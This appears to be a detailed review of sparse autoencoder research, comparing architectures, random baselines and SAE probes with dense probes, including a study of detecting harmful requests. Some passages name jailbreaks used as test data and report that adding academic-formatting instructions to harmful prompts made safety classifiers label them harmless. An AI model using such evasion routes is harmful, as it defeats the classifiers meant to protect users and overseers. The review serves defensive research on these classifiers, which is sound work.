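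Researchers don't know how deep the hierarchies in a real language model are or how much its features vary in strength, and the paper notes this uncertainty about its own settings. These results therefore can't establish which architecture finds more of a real model's features, but they make it less likely that the L1 penalty always produces worse directions.

L1 SAEs also had no trouble with dead latents as long as λ rose gradually at the start of training. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more latents that rarely fired, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. These latents may cause some of the top-k family's disadvantage at a very low L0.

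None of the SAEs matched an ordinary probe. Logistic regression on the artificial activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they use labels and a cut-off tuned for each feature, whereas an SAE latent counts as active whenever it is above zero. Still, every feature in this data is a direction by construction, as SAEs assume, so the gap can't be due to concepts being represented in some other way.

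### What happens when part of the dictionary is random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with a simpler artificial test. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. To match the data, they gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Plain top-k recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, 3 of the 3,200 features.

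This is a large advantage for plain top-k, but the experiment had no L1 SAE, and its data suits top-k. The number of active features per sample averages 20, with a standard deviation of at most about 4.5, so a fixed K of 20 is nearly right for every sample. This is unlikely to be true of real text.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench's data, which includes correlations and hierarchies. With K = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for top-k and 0.322 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka had the lowest similarity, 0.309, although *SynthSAEBench* found it best. The two papers used different training settings and measures of recovery, which evidently affect rankings on artificial data.

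For their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while restricting what they could learn:

- In the frozen decoder SAE, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, and training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder SAE, each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

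If the standard metrics measure what an SAE has learned, fully trained SAEs should beat these versions easily. The main tests used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
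|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also asked a language model to describe 200 latents from each SAE and to predict from the descriptions when the latents would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, and that current metrics can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

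"Match" is too strong a word, because the headline comparison takes the best baseline separately for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on one-latent probing, but its RAVEL score of 0.554 is barely above the 0.5 for doing nothing. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The RAVEL test is barely informative on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, because even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 there.

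The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen latent much closer to a real feature, and its encoder is trained without restriction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 to such a feature. At that limit, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the one-latent probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637.

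Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seem to behave similarly early in training. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. An SAE can apparently get most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to a large random dictionary. The soft-frozen versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU reconstructed about as well as fully trained L1 SAEs, which is a good reason not to read much into top-k's advantage in reconstruction.

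As with BatchTopK, the frozen versions of plain top-k stayed competitive in these tests. Korznikov and colleagues infer that plain top-k succeeded on artificial data only because the set-up was simple. That may be true, but the inference is weak, because they also argue that these metrics can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

### Why two random controls give different answers

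Chanin also tested a random SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and this one scored far below the trained SAE, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents. The random SAE's encoder and decoder were random and untrained. Chanin adjusted only a single threshold so that about 125 latents were active per token, as in the trained SAE. A third SAE had the trained encoder but a shuffled decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction.

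| SAE | Sparse probing, k = 5 | SCR, N = 10 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Trained encoder, shuffled decoder | 0.857 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

The shuffled SAE explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. A probe uses only the latent values, which come from the encoder, so destroying the decoder did not affect its accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder SAE had a trained encoder, so its good probing results are unsurprising. Their frozen encoder SAE is the fairer comparison for probing. With five latents, it scored 0.118 lower than the fully trained version, close to the 0.114 gap in Chanin's experiment. The two studies used different SAEs and partly different datasets, so the close agreement is partly luck, but their results don't contradict each other.

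Both random encoders scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will respond somewhat more to French than to English, and the selection step picks them out. An SAE that has learned nothing can therefore score close to 0.75 on probing with five latents, so only the part of a score above that level is evidence of learning.

The controls also differ on RAVEL. The frozen encoder SAE scored 0.641 because its decoder had learned to reconstruct the activation as well as it could from random latents. Chanin's random SAE had not learned to reconstruct activations, so its output probably disrupted the model so badly that even the facts that should have stayed the same came out wrong. That would explain its score below 0.5. A low RAVEL score can therefore reflect poor reconstruction as well as poor separation of concepts, as it probably did for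 the L1 SAE on GPT-2 small.

SCR passes this test easily. The trained SAE scored 0.208 and both damaged ones scored zero, so SCR responds to something that an SAE learns, despite its failures elsewhere. The difference was less clear on TPP, where the trained SAE scored 0.046 (standard deviation 0.029) and the random one scored 0.002.

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which found that SAEs pick out features even in untrained transformers. These transformers still receive a distinct vector for each token, so some latents can respond to particular words even though the model has learned nothing. Interpretable latents are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found how a model represents concepts.

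### The gaps between top-k and L1 beside the noise

On one-latent probing, the differences between architectures mostly fall below the threshold of 0.035. Top-k and JumpReLU SAEs differed by at most 0.02 in the published comparison, so a single run of each can't rank them. The L1 SAEs' lead at high L0 is based on two L0 targets. Averaging two SAEs of each type would lower the threshold to about 0.025 if the noise is independent, but this threshold accounts only for noise in the test. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.026 between BatchTopK SAEs trained from different seeds. Even if that figure were exact, two single SAEs would have to differ by about 0.07 to be ranked. L1's lead is therefore better evidence that L1 SAEs are competitive at probing than that they are the best.

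The gap on the original SHIFT task is much larger. The top-k SAE's profession accuracy was 11 points higher than that of the two residual-stream L1 SAEs. This corresponds to about 0.32 on the SCR scale if training on balanced data would give 93% accuracy, as in the original experiment. The threshold of 0.031 is for an average over eight pairs of classes. A single pair might have nearly three times as much noise, but the gap would still be well above a threshold raised to match. It is less clear whether the gap would remain if the SAEs were retrained or another pair were chosen.

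Matryoshka's 30–40% lead on SCR would also exceed the noise in the test, since it would be at least 0.08 on a score of about 0.26. On TPP, by contrast, a difference of 0.063 at N = 20 would be larger than the Gemma Scope SAE's entire score. The metric also failed on artificial data, so L1's last place on TPP should count for very little.

RAVEL scores vary very little when the SAE stays the same, but estimates of the variation between training seeds disagree. Scores for the five SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* had a standard deviation of 0.009, which gives a threshold of about 0.035 for a convincing difference. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 for three BatchTopK SAEs, which would raise the threshold to at least 0.14. In Chaudhary and Geiger's similar test on GPT-2 small, top-k beat L1 by 0.28 to 0.30 at layer 1,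 which is convincing on either estimate. The gap of 0.06 to 0.08 at layer 5 exceeds only the lower threshold. However, neither estimate comes from GPT-2 small.

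## Sparse autoencoder probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compares SAE probes with ordinary probes of model activations on 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones did not improve average results in any setting they tried. Their main experiments used JumpReLU SAEs, and a replication used top-k SAEs. L1 SAEs appear only in a comparison of eight architectures, where newer designs were not significantly better than older ones.

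### Why latents might help a probe

An ordinary probe on Gemma-2-9B, the model in the main experiments, fits a weight for each of about 3,500 activation entries. With twenty labelled texts, many sets of weights separate the classes perfectly, and most of them will do worse on new texts. A probe on 16 latents fits far fewer weights, so it is much less likely to separate the classes by chance. If one of those latents already represents the concept, a few examples might be enough to find it.

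Similar reasoning applies when one class is rare, because the probe then has few examples of it. If some labels are wrong, a dense probe can fit the errors, while a probe on a few meaningful latents may not be able to. If the test texts differ from the training texts, a latent for the concept should be more reliable than a pattern found only in the training set.

SAE probes might also do worse than ordinary probes, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation and the experimenter has to pick the latents using the same scarce or faulty labels. Suppose there are two positive and two negative texts, and 1,000 irrelevant latents each fire on a random quarter of all texts. The chance that any given one fires on both positive texts and neither negative one is 0.25² × 0.75², or 3.5%, so about 35 irrelevant latents would separate the four texts perfectly by chance.

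### The method

The datasets are all binary classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, which sport an athlete plays and whether a tweet is happy. Texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from layer 20, where the ordinary probes did best. They took the activation of the last token, which the model computes after processing the whole text.

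For an SAE probe, they encoded this activation with the SAE, chose k latents by difference in means, as SAEBench does, and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty on its weights. This penalty is separate from the one used to train L1 SAEs.

In a preliminary run, the SAE's width hardly affected the scores, but a higher L0 and a larger k both improved them. The researchers therefore used the SAEs with the highest L0 at widths of 16k, 131k and about a million, with k = 16 and k = 128. They chose these settings using test scores, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data, though it would favour the SAE probes if anything.

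The five baselines work on the activations directly:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the usual linear probe;
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components;
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

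To measure the practical benefit of SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined someone who trains every available method and uses the one with the highest AUC on validation data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test:

gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.93 and a test AUC of 0.92, while an SAE probe has 0.94 and 0.90. The SAE probe is selected because it has the higher validation AUC, so the gain in test AUC is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02. Adding a method can therefore make results worse if its validation score is high by chance.

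The rule matters because taking the best test score for each dataset would reward luck. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. But validation scores could not reliably predict which ones, and the researchers concluded that the wins were probably chance.

### Results in ordinary and difficult conditions

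With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This isn't surprising, since a dense probe has little trouble when data are plentiful. The harder settings were meant to give SAE probes a better chance:

| Setting | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | No average gain |
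| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0% to 50% | SAE probe worse on average |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | SAE probe often worse |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Validation scores would be misleading there because the validation data have the same wrong labels or unshifted texts as the training data. SAE probes had higher test AUC in many cases with wrong labels, but they performed poorly as the share of wrong labels rose.

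One objection to the test is that adding several SAE probes at once gives more chances for one of them to have a lucky validation score, which works against them. But the best SAE probe also lost on average in direct comparisons, so the selection rule does not explain the result. At very small sample sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The rule therefore often chose SAE probes when data were scarcest, where they should have helped most, yet there was still no average gain.

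The replication on Llama-3.1-8B used SAEs that the paper describes as top-k, with 128k latents and an L0 of 55. On a few datasets, SAE probes did better than any had on Gemma, but they again gave no significant advantage in ordinary conditions and no gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Since L0 mattered on Gemma, an SAE with a higher L0 might have done somewhat better. The replication did not include shifted test data.

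A commenter on the follow-up post argued that even an ideal SAE, with one perfectly accurate latent for each of the model's features, might lose this comparison. The experiments use the same layer for every dataset, and the model may represent some concepts as a single feature only at other layers. Other concepts may combine many features at every layer, and a dense probe can use dozens of weakly predictive features while a probe with k = 16 can't. Another commenter replied that the fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes but probably doesn't make a big difference. The objection is reasonable, but it is more relevant to whether SAEs find a model's features than to which probe to use.

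### The "living room" latent

One of the shifted datasets shows why a latent with a sensible description can still fail. The task is to detect the phrase "living room" in English training texts and, for the shifted test, in French translations. Latent 122774 had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on the French ones. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French one at all.

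An automatic method had described the latent as responding to "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". This description fits the English examples but omits the latent's dependence on language, so someone choosing latents by their descriptions could reasonably have expected this one to work in French. The latent probably depends on language because the SAE was trained mostly on English text and gained little from learning a latent for all languages.

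Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes failed on shifted texts because they included irrelevant latents. For three of the datasets, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets but did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop from the original to the shifted texts, so most of the problem lay in the relevant latents. The ranking was also not entirely reliable. On the French texts, the latent that o1 ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had an AUC of 0.65, slightly higher than that of the "living room" latent.

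### Eight architectures in order of release

The comparison most relevant to L1 and top-k SAEs uses the SAEBench set on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at a width of 16k. It covers eight architectures, which are the benchmark's seven types with the two L1 recipes counted separately. The L1 recipes were published first (October 2023 and April 2024), top-k was fourth (June 2024) and Matryoshka was last (December 2024). Kantamneni and colleagues averaged each SAE's test AUC over all datasets with k = 16. They then took each architecture's highest average at any L0, because results at a single L0 were noisy.

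Newer sparse autoencoder architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the harder settings, they also improved results slightly at most. The follow-up post calls any improvement "marginal at best" and contrasts it with the clear progress in reconstruction over the same period.

This is fair evidence that the choice between L1 and top-k matters little for a 16-latent probe, but it doesn't measure the difference between them. The paper shows the scores only as plots and tests for a trend over time, not for a gap between two particular types. Both L1 recipes come first in the sequence, so a weakness peculiar to L1 SAEs could produce a slight upward trend even if every later design were equally good. The L0 values also aren't matched, because each architecture gets its best L0. That suits someone who cares only about accuracy, but it may help L1 SAEs,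 since their best one-latent results in SAEBench came at an L0 above 200.

The lack of significance is also weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. The paper compares the trend with the spread of scores across datasets, which is large because some tasks are much harder than others. But every architecture is tested on the same tasks, so averaging the difference between two architectures' scores on each dataset would be more sensitive. Chanin's audit found very little noise in this test, so it might well detect a small difference between two SAEs, though a claim about architectures would still need several training seeds. The Python package *sae probes* now runs the same tasks on any SAE that the SAELens library can load, which should make a matched comparison of L1 and top-k fairly easy.

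### Finding errors in the datasets

SAE probes looked more promising for finding faults in the data. One of the datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585 in the widest SAE fires on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were mislabelled, such as "He will can go", which was labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, human judges disagreed with 13% of the labels.

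They then trained three classifiers on the original labels: a logistic regression on the activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only latent 369585. All three agreed with the majority vote about equally often overall. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst. If the overall accuracies are equal, the single latent must do worse on the correctly labelled sentences. For example, a 30-point advantage on the mislabelled quarter would mean a 10-point deficit on the rest. The result therefore seems to give only limited support to the idea that a probe on few latents can't learn the errors. The single latent is useful for finding suspect labels but is no better than the other two at classifying grammar.

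Logistic regression could find suspect labels too. The sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently called ungrammatical included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn". It could also reveal a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space. The researchers first noticed this through a latent that reached an AUC of 0.82 by responding mainly to full stops, but when they ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

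Some of the faults make the 113 datasets a less reliable test of probes. A single latent separated each of three news topics from the other texts with an AUC of about 0.99. The same latent perfectly separated short texts from long ones in another dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was responding to text length. A high score on the three news tasks, from any kind of probe, is therefore weak evidence that the model's activations represent the topic.

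The follow-up post describes this kind of work as the best current case for SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents with descriptions and examples, made the problems much easier to spot. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction, so running it on other text might reveal the strongest spurious cue but miss the second or third. Neuronpedia's descriptions still need checking, since one latent detected Italian places and works (AUC 0.989) but its description mentioned only "names of researchers and scientific authors".

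### Pooling over tokens

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) had reported more favourable results at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, using SAEs whose activations they suspected an L1 penalty had shrunk. The study is therefore one of the few tests of L1 SAEs against dense probes. They max-pooled the latents, taking each one's maximum over all the tokens of a prompt instead of its value on the last token. These classifiers matched or slightly beat classifiers on raw activations when the test prompts were synthetic, but raw activations from the last token did better on a dataset labelled "human".

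Max-pooling is a poor way to treat raw activations, however. A latent's maximum shows how strongly its concept appeared anywhere in the text, but a single entry of a raw activation usually doesn't represent a concept, and the maxima of different entries can come from different tokens. Suppose two tokens have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a concept lies along the direction (1, 1). Each token has a component of about 1.4 along that direction, but max-pooling gives (2, 2), whose component is about 2.8, so the concept seems twice as strong as it was on either token.

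Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested a better way to combine tokens, called an attention probe:

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), with weights wₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation of token t. The learned vector v measures how much evidence each token gives for the concept, and q determines how much weight the token receives. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The probe can learn to give most of the weight to the few tokens that matter.

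Last-token SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of a random subset of the datasets. With max-pooled latents, the rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added the attention probe to the baselines and allowed either pooled or last-token methods on both sides. The paper says the subset has 60 datasets, but its appendix lists 46, and the percentages correspond to one, nine and four out of 46.

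The appendix also gives the AUC for each dataset. The SAE column in this table uses an L0 of 408 and k = 128:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Average of all 46 | 0.934 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

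Pooling helped SAE probes on tasks such as identifying the emotion of a tweet, where any word may contain the clue. It hurt them on tasks such as physical common sense, where the model has to relate several parts of the text and the last token is more informative. On average, the pooled SAE probe still did worse than a linear probe that used only the last token. The win rates slightly understate the SAE probes' performance, because logistic regression already had an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets, which left almost no room for improvement.

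Attention pooling probably doesn't account for all of Anthropic's results. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters), the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The "living room" latent showed the opposite pattern. The concept may explain the difference, since dangerous biology is a broad subject rather than a particular English phrase. The SAE was also trained on data that was 90% biology text. Bricken and colleagues tested one subject, presented their findings as preliminary, and suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

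They also used their SAE to find a spurious cue in the synthetic data. One latent detected instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in harmless prompts. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier labelled almost all of them harmless. An attack using phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which were identified from the activation entries with the largest weights, was far less effective. This is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than single activation entries, but it doesn't show that they are better than running a whole probe over other text, the baseline later used to find the full stops in the ChatGPT data.

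### Summing and binarising all the latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found a clearer advantage for SAEs. They used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope with an L0 near 100 to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents instead of a selected subset. On multilingual toxicity, this gave an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90 across training set sizes, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the raw activations.

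The raw-activation probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used the whole text. The five-point difference may therefore come largely from pooling, as much of the gain did in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. The SAE classifier's advantage was also less consistent when a classifier trained on one language was applied to another. In that setting, the full set of latents had the highest peak scores, but small selections of latents had better average scores and varied less.

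Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same binarisation in their pooled experiment and found that it made SAE probes worse. This wasn't an exact replication, because they took each latent's maximum over the text instead of its sum. A latent with a value of 0.3 on each of five tokens has a sum of 1.5 and passes the threshold of 1, but its maximum is only 0.3. They also selected latents instead of using all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since the classifiers, selected latents and baselines also differ. The obvious next test would be an attention probe on the data of Gallifant and colleagues.

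### Later attempts to beat the dense probe

Later work has not shown a convincing advantage for SAE probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained probes on the latents of a top-k SAE for eight text classification datasets and reports that they never did better than probes on raw activations. A related method, which searches for the best sparse code for each text instead of computing it with an encoder, averaged 92.38, compared with 92.21 for raw activations. This difference is weak evidence that the method is better, because it is about the same size as the reported uncertainty of 0.16 and the paper has a corrigendum.

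SAEs can also be trained with labels. *ProbeSAE*, a set of published SAEs, adds a probe's objective to the training. On a dataset of positive and negative tweets, this raised the AUC of a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B from 0.790 to 0.827, just above the 0.823 of a dense probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC rose from 0.712 to 0.879, just below the dense probe's 0.888. Unlike ordinary SAE training, however, this method needs labels.

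## Detecting harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, the Google DeepMind interpretability team behind Gemma Scope tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on jailbreaks that did not appear in the training data. The team had expected them to do better, and it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. All the probing experiments used JumpReLU SAEs, so they help show whether to use an SAE for this task but don't compare L1 with top-k.

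### The task and the data

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that would matter to people with no interest in interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would be useful for ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible. They chose to detect harmful intent, meaning the user is asking for help with something harmful. The label depends only on the request, so a prompt still counts as harmful if a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies.

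The unfamiliar test used different datasets and different jailbreaks from the training data:

| | Training data | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, "cocky genius", role play in a television show, a suffix of the GCG type | Evil Confidant, Pliny's "Google" prompt |
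| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The instructions in the third row stop a probe from relying on dangerous words. A prompt that quotes a dangerous request and asks how many words the request contains is harmless, because the model only has to count. A probe can't rely on the wording of particular jailbreaks either. The researchers added jailbreaks to the harmful prompts, so recognising the AIM jailbreak would help a probe in training, but not in the unfamiliar test, where AIM does not appear.

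### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, where results were most reliable. Smith and colleagues either took each latent's maximum over all tokens or used its value at the marker that closes the user's turn. Taking the maximum worked only slightly better, whereas it had helped SAE probes considerably in Anthropic's test on biological weapons. The gain was probably small because the model gathers information about the prompt at that marker.

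A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not separate the training prompts. Probes with about five latents came close to the dense probe, and those with about 20 could fit the training data. These probes were also nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the latents by difference in means or with an L1-penalised regression.

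They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. With weights w, such a probe computes

w · x̂ = w · (Dz + c) = (Dᵀw) · z + w · c

This is a weighted sum of all the active latents plus a constant, so a poor score can't be due to using too few latents. The table shows how much worse this probe did than a probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Training | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
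|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, the reconstruction probe scored about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. It would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 50 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with at most one for the dense probe. The SAE apparently discards information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but matters on unfamiliar ones. Another possible explanation is that the SAE keeps this information but a probe trained on familiar prompts gives it too little weight.

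### Attempts to improve the SAE probes

Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. The team therefore trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and finetuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, and finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. For the reconstruction probe, it closed only about a fifth of the gap on unfamiliar prompts.

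Smith and colleagues also tried resetting some of the latents before finetuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts. In another test, they added the probe's own prompts to the SAE's finetuning data. Neither change made a significant difference, which makes it less likely that the SAEs had simply seen too few examples of harmful requests, although the researchers thought noise might have hidden small improvements.

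SAEs were more useful for checking the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The dense probe also benefited from this cleanup, so the scores somewhat understate what the SAE contributed. But on this evidence, the best procedure is to use the SAE to clean the data and then train a dense probe.

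### JumpReLU, top-k and Gated SAEs

The same post compares JumpReLU, top-k and Gated SAEs on reconstruction and interpretability, but not on probing. It includes no L1 SAE. The SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on chat data at the same layer of the same model.

The comparison came out of an attempt to remove latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, which often seem to have no clear meaning. JumpReLU and top-k SAEs both have such latents, because both control only the average number of active latents. Suppose an SAE has four latents and an L0 of 1. Each latent could fire on 25% of tokens, or one could fire on 97% and the other three on 1% each. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency fᵢ, which makes the penalty proportional to

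Σ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With f₀ = 0.1, this sum is 3.5 for the even SAE and 10.4 for the uneven one. The change largely eliminated the high-frequency latents. Reconstruction became slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with top-k and Gated SAEs.

The interpretability ranking depended on how the researchers averaged the scores. When every latent counted equally, top-k and Gated SAEs were slightly ahead. When latents counted in proportion to how often they fired, Gated SAEs did best at low L0, and the JumpReLU SAEs became more interpretable at high L0. These results don't show how well a top-k SAE would have detected harmful intent. The top-k replication in the 113-dataset study gives some reason to doubt that it would have matched the dense probe.

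### The team's position since

Smith and colleagues found the probing result "disheartening", but it alone would not have made them change direction. They were also influenced by other researchers' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and by the lack of convincing successes. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless. They turned to comparing models before and after a change in training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They still encouraged work on specific flaws in SAEs and named Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example.

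In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a much larger set of SAEs that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing a single activation. Google DeepMind believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

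In the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they are interested in using SAEs to trace computations and debug strange behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", so the release is not really a reversal. It uses JumpReLU SAEs with Matryoshka training and adopts two techniques from the earlier study. McDougall and colleagues finetune the ordinary SAEs on the model's own replies to produce the chat SAEs, and they add a penalty that removes latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They evaluate the SAEs on reconstruction and interpretability, and list comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems.

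In the same month, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He wrote that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely and now measures its progress on practical tasks. He called it a tactical error to have judged the 2024 SAE work by reconstruction and sparsity, and conceded that the prediction that SAE probes would generalise better "by and large seems to have been false". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had "become a big convert to probes". The team's view of SAEs thus seems to have changed little between the negative results and the end of 2025.

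### Whether the failure counts against SAEs

Judging SAEs by this experiment requires assuming that a good SAE isolates the model's concepts and that a classifier built on a few of those concepts should generalise better than a dense probe. Under these assumptions, the SAEs must be poor because their probes generalised worse.

Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, rejects the assumption about classifiers. In an exchange he copied into the comments on the DeepMind post, he argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give probes that generalise much better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This might have been true, but it is not a claim about SAEs, and he thought the arguments for it were already fairly weak.

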